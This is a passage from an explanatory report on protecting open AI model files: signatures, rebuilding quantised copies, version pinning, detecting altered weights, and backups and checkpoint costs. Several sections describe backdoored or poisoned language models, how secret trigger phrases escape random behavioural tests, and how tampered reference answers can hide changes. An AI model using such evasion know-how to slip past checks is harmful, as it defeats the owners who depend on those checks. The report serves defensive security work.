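The closest count comes from *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), which found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21 percent. A signed commit identifies who changed a repository, which is slightly different from signing the model itself. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face didn't make users' public keys available, so the researchers had to rely on the website to check which signatures were valid. That gives little protection if an intruder controls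 the website. Both studies came before OMS, so they don't show how common signing is now.

### Checking a compressed copy against the original

The developer's signature covers only the original weights, not the quantised copies that volunteers make. Volunteers can sign their own copies, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest volunteer could put an equally valid signature on a backdoored file.

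A sceptical user could repeat the quantisation and compare hashes. Debian's developers have made this kind of check possible for ordinary software. In continuous tests, more than 96 percent of the packages in one release come out identical when rebuilt. Liu and Tsai looked for the information needed to do the same with the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of 198 repositories, 148 had public original weights and any other data the quantisation needed. None fully recorded the software build used to produce the file, including the compiler and type of processor.

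The build matters because computers can round the same calculation differently. For example, a program calculating 1.1 × 1.1 + 0.045 to two significant digits gets 1.2 if it rounds after each step (1.21 → 1.2, then 1.245 → 1.2), but 1.3 if it rounds only at the end (1.255 → 1.3). The differences in practice are much smaller, but they can still change how the quantiser scales a block of weights, and so change the file's hash.

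The result of 0 out of 198 reflects missing records, which GGUF has no standard place to store, and doesn't mean that the files can't be rebuilt. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories. They reproduced one using only the published information, and seven on an ordinary PC processor after supplying the rounding setting and the exact number type of each tensor. All four repositories belonged to one publisher, so other publishers' files may be harder or easier to rebuild.

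Publishers could make rebuilding easier with almost no loss of model quality. In one test, a compiler setting that made different machines produce identical files raised perplexity by only 0.06 percent. But rebuilding detects only tampering during conversion. If the original publisher designed a model to misbehave after compression, a faithful rebuild produces the same harmful file.

### What a valid signature leaves open

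A signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show that the model is safe, because the publisher may have signed a harmful model deliberately, or without knowing that someone had poisoned its training data. Help Net Security's *SBOMs, signing, and provenance still don't tell you if software is safe* (2026), an opinion piece, makes the same point about ordinary programs. Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) guidance, which agencies from seven other countries co-signed, warns that hashes and signatures don't reveal changes made before publication.

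An attacker with a stolen signing key can sign any file. Sigstore makes keys harder to steal, but an intruder who controls the publisher's account or automated build can still obtain a valid signature. Similarly, Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a software package uploaded with a stolen token gets the same registry signature as a genuine one. Sigstore's public log might help the publisher notice a malicious release, but one from the usual build could look like any other entry.

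An attacker who controls the storage can replace the current model with an older version that has a known fault but still carries a valid signature. Kliukovkin therefore recommends checking the signer, the model's name and, where possible, its version. A program must also refuse a model whose signature is missing, because an attacker can delete the signature file.

A check at download doesn't detect later changes to the file. Kliukovkin proposes checking models when KServe, a system for running models on company clusters, downloads them. The developers were still reviewing the proposal in July 2026. Another program that can write to the same folder could still change the model after the check. Giving the serving program read-only access reduces the risk but doesn't restrict other programs.

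Checking more often is practical if the program calculates hashes while it is already reading the data. In Kliukovkin's test, hashing a 140 GB model during the download added less than 0.1 percent to the time, while hashing it afterwards added 53 percent, or about 20 minutes, because the computer had to read the whole file from disk again. A loading program could also hash the weights as it reads them into memory. The test machine had a fairly slow disk, so hashing might add a more noticeable delay on faster equipment.

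### Pinning a download to one version

A download command that gives only a model's name normally fetches the newest version, so it may fetch different files later. Pinning avoids this by specifying one exact version. On Hugging Face, the user can do this by setting `revision` to the version's commit hash, a long identifier. A branch or tag name, such as "main", is less reliable because the publisher can later point it at different files.

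Anyone who pinned a Mir2k model before its later update would not have received the hostile template, but the file would still have contained the hidden malware. Custom code in a second repository needs its own pin.

Even when users request an exact revision, they depend on the hub to send the right files. A user who keeps their own list of hashes from the first download can check later downloads without trusting the hub, but the list can't show that the first download was the right one (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*). A signature from the expected publisher helps verify the first download, within the limits already described.

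Pinning also blocks useful updates, including security fixes, so somebody has to review new versions and change the pin. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends a registry of exact model versions that an organisation has checked, tested and approved. The organisation can then restrict its serving machines to models from the registry.

### Looking for altered weights

An owner with a trusted copy can find altered tensors by hashing each tensor in both files and comparing the hashes. This detects even a single flipped bit, and it may show how much of the model needs replacing. The owner has to check every tensor, because if an attacker has altered one of several hundred, checking a random tenth of them has only a 10 percent chance of finding the change.

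An owner who has trained a public model further can't detect tampering by comparing its hash with the public version's, because training may change every tensor. The owner needs a trusted copy of the further-trained model instead. Cisco has released a tool that checks two models' weights for signs of common origin, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). Because the tool relies partly on patterns that survive further training, it is useful for tracing where a model came from, but it would probably still match a sabotaged copy to the original.

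Liu and Tsai tested whether statistics could separate tampering from the rounding differences between honest quantised copies. Random changes could go undetected if they affected up to about 0.2 percent of the weights. In a model with 7 billion weights, that is

7,000,000,000 × 0.002 = 14,000,000 weights.

A statistical comparison also failed to detect a targeted edit to the table that turns tokens into numbers. Because a few well-chosen changes can disable a language model, such a comparison is a poor substitute for checking hashes.

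Behavioural tests help when no trusted file exists, or when the fault may be in the program that runs the model. The owner asks the model a fixed set of questions at regular intervals and compares its answers with earlier ones. This can reveal obvious damage quickly, but rare faults are easy to miss. If an alteration affects one question in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 random questions include an affected one is

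1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5%.

The owner would need about 30,000 questions for a 95 percent chance. Random questions will almost never contain a backdoor's secret trigger phrase.

The owner should also run the comparison on the same software and hardware with random choices turned off, or even an unaltered model may give different answers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre adds that the owner must protect the reference data, since an attacker who can change the expected answers can hide a change to the model.

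### Keeping copies an attacker can't destroy

An owner who finds tampering should disconnect the affected machines before cancelling stolen credentials, in case cancelling them triggers a wipe, as with Shai-Hulud. The owner then needs the newest copy from before the tampering. A signed manifest saved with each checkpoint makes later changes to that checkpoint easy to find. But if the attacker had already altered the training program, the manifest may match a checkpoint that was sabotaged before it was saved, so restoring a checkpoint from before the intrusion is safer.

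| Protection | How it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned storage | Keeps the old version when someone overwrites or deletes a file | An attacker with enough permission deletes the old versions too |
| Copies that nobody can overwrite | The storage system refuses changes until a set date | The owner locks in a copy that is already bad, or notices the attack after that date |
| An offline copy | Malware can't reach a disconnected drive | The copy is out of date, or the drive has failed |
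| Separate credentials | Training machines can add backups but can't change or delete them | An administrator uses one password, or one infected laptop, for both systems |
| Practice restores | Staff discover missing or unreadable files before an emergency | They test only the weights and not the rest of the system |

Versioned storage and an offline copy work best together. Versioning makes it easy to undo a mistake or a recent attack, and the offline copy lets the owner restore the model if an intruder gains full control of the storage account.

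In a practice restore, staff should copy the model to a clean machine, check its hashes, load it and compare its answers with saved ones. For an unfinished training run, they should also resume training briefly, since a checkpoint can load correctly and still lack something needed for training.

### What to save with the weights

A finished model needs its configuration, tokenizer and chat template as well as its weights. An unfinished one also needs the state of its optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight. If it stores each in 4 bytes, a model with 7 billion weights needs

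7,000,000,000 × 2 × 4 bytes = 56 GB

for the averages. Training programs often keep a more precise 4-byte copy of the weights too, which adds 28 GB. Together with the ordinary 14 GB of weights, the checkpoint takes up 98 GB, seven times as much as the weights alone.

An owner can resume training from a backup of only the weights, but the optimiser has to rebuild its running averages, which may disrupt progress for a while. To continue the same run, the owner also needs the optimiser state, the position in the training data and the state of the random number generator.

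If every checkpoint is bad, the owner's last resort is to retrain the model from its training data and code. HITRUST, an organisation that publishes security requirements, lists both among the AI files to back up, along with fine-tuning data, models and system settings. Kyndryl, which sells backup services, also recommends saving the software environment, which is particularly useful for old pickle checkpoints because they may not load without the original libraries.

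Some files need a backup even though the owner knows how to make them again. Many quantised models depend on a calibration file, which records how much each weight matters to the model's output. Liu and Tsai recalculated one of these files using the same model and text, but none of the new file's 186 sets of values exactly matched the original. Quantising the model with the new file instead of the original changed 141 of its 335 tensors. An owner who wants to reproduce the quantised model exactly therefore has to keep the original calibration file.

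### How much training could an attack erase?

The time between protected checkpoints determines how much computation an attacker can destroy. Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 graphics processors (GPUs) at $2 an hour each and makes one protected checkpoint a day. The most it can lose is

1,000 × $2 × 24 = $48,000.

If the attack is equally likely at any time of day, the average loss is half that, or $24,000. An attacker who knows the schedule could wait until just before the next checkpoint and cause nearly the full loss.

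| Time between protected checkpoints | Largest loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| 1 day | $48,000 | $24,000 |
| 1 week | $336,000 | $168,000 |

Only checkpoints that the attacker can't alter count, however often the training cluster saves its own.

These losses are for an attack that the company notices at once. If an attacker altered the weights and the company noticed only ten days later, it would have to discard ten days of training, worth $480,000, plus up to another $48,000 of training to get back to the previous daily checkpoint. If it had kept only the last week's checkpoints, it would have no good one left.

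Keeping more checkpoints is cheap by comparison. At the same ratio, a checkpoint of a model with 70 billion weights takes up 980 GB. If storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, keeping 30 of them costs

30 × 980 × $0.02 = $588 a month.

The calculation leaves out staff time and the cost of idle machines. If the company keeps paying for the 1,000 GPUs while it investigates, each hour adds $2,000. Sysdig's recovery estimate covers a different loss, that of rebuilding a model a company has adapted.

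### Official guidance and the evidence for it

Government agencies recommend most of these measures. The Australian guidance, updated in March 2026, covers safer file formats, hashes, signatures and repeated performance tests. An earlier guide from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) advises letting only a few privileged users access weights and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. The US National Security Agency's guidance on AI data recommends hashes to detect changes and signatures to authenticate approved revisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025).

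A draft from NIST, the US standards agency, calls for protected and regularly tested backups of critical AI assets, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. The European standards body ETSI requires recovery plans for attacks on AI, so that operators can restore a "known good state", AI News reports. ETSI also requires developers to provide hashes for model components.

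The evidence is strongest for hashes. Nobody knows a practical way to alter a file without changing its hash under a modern method such as SHA-256, so an owner can detect tampering without recognising the attack. Researchers have also tested restricted loading on real malicious files, with good results. The evidence for behavioural tests is weaker, because PoisonGPT and several backdoored models passed ordinary tests. Support for approved-version registries and two-person control comes mainly from general security practice, and their value depends on whether staff follow the rules under pressure.

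A company can test its backups by doing a practice restore, which shows whether the copies work, how long recovery takes and which files are missing.
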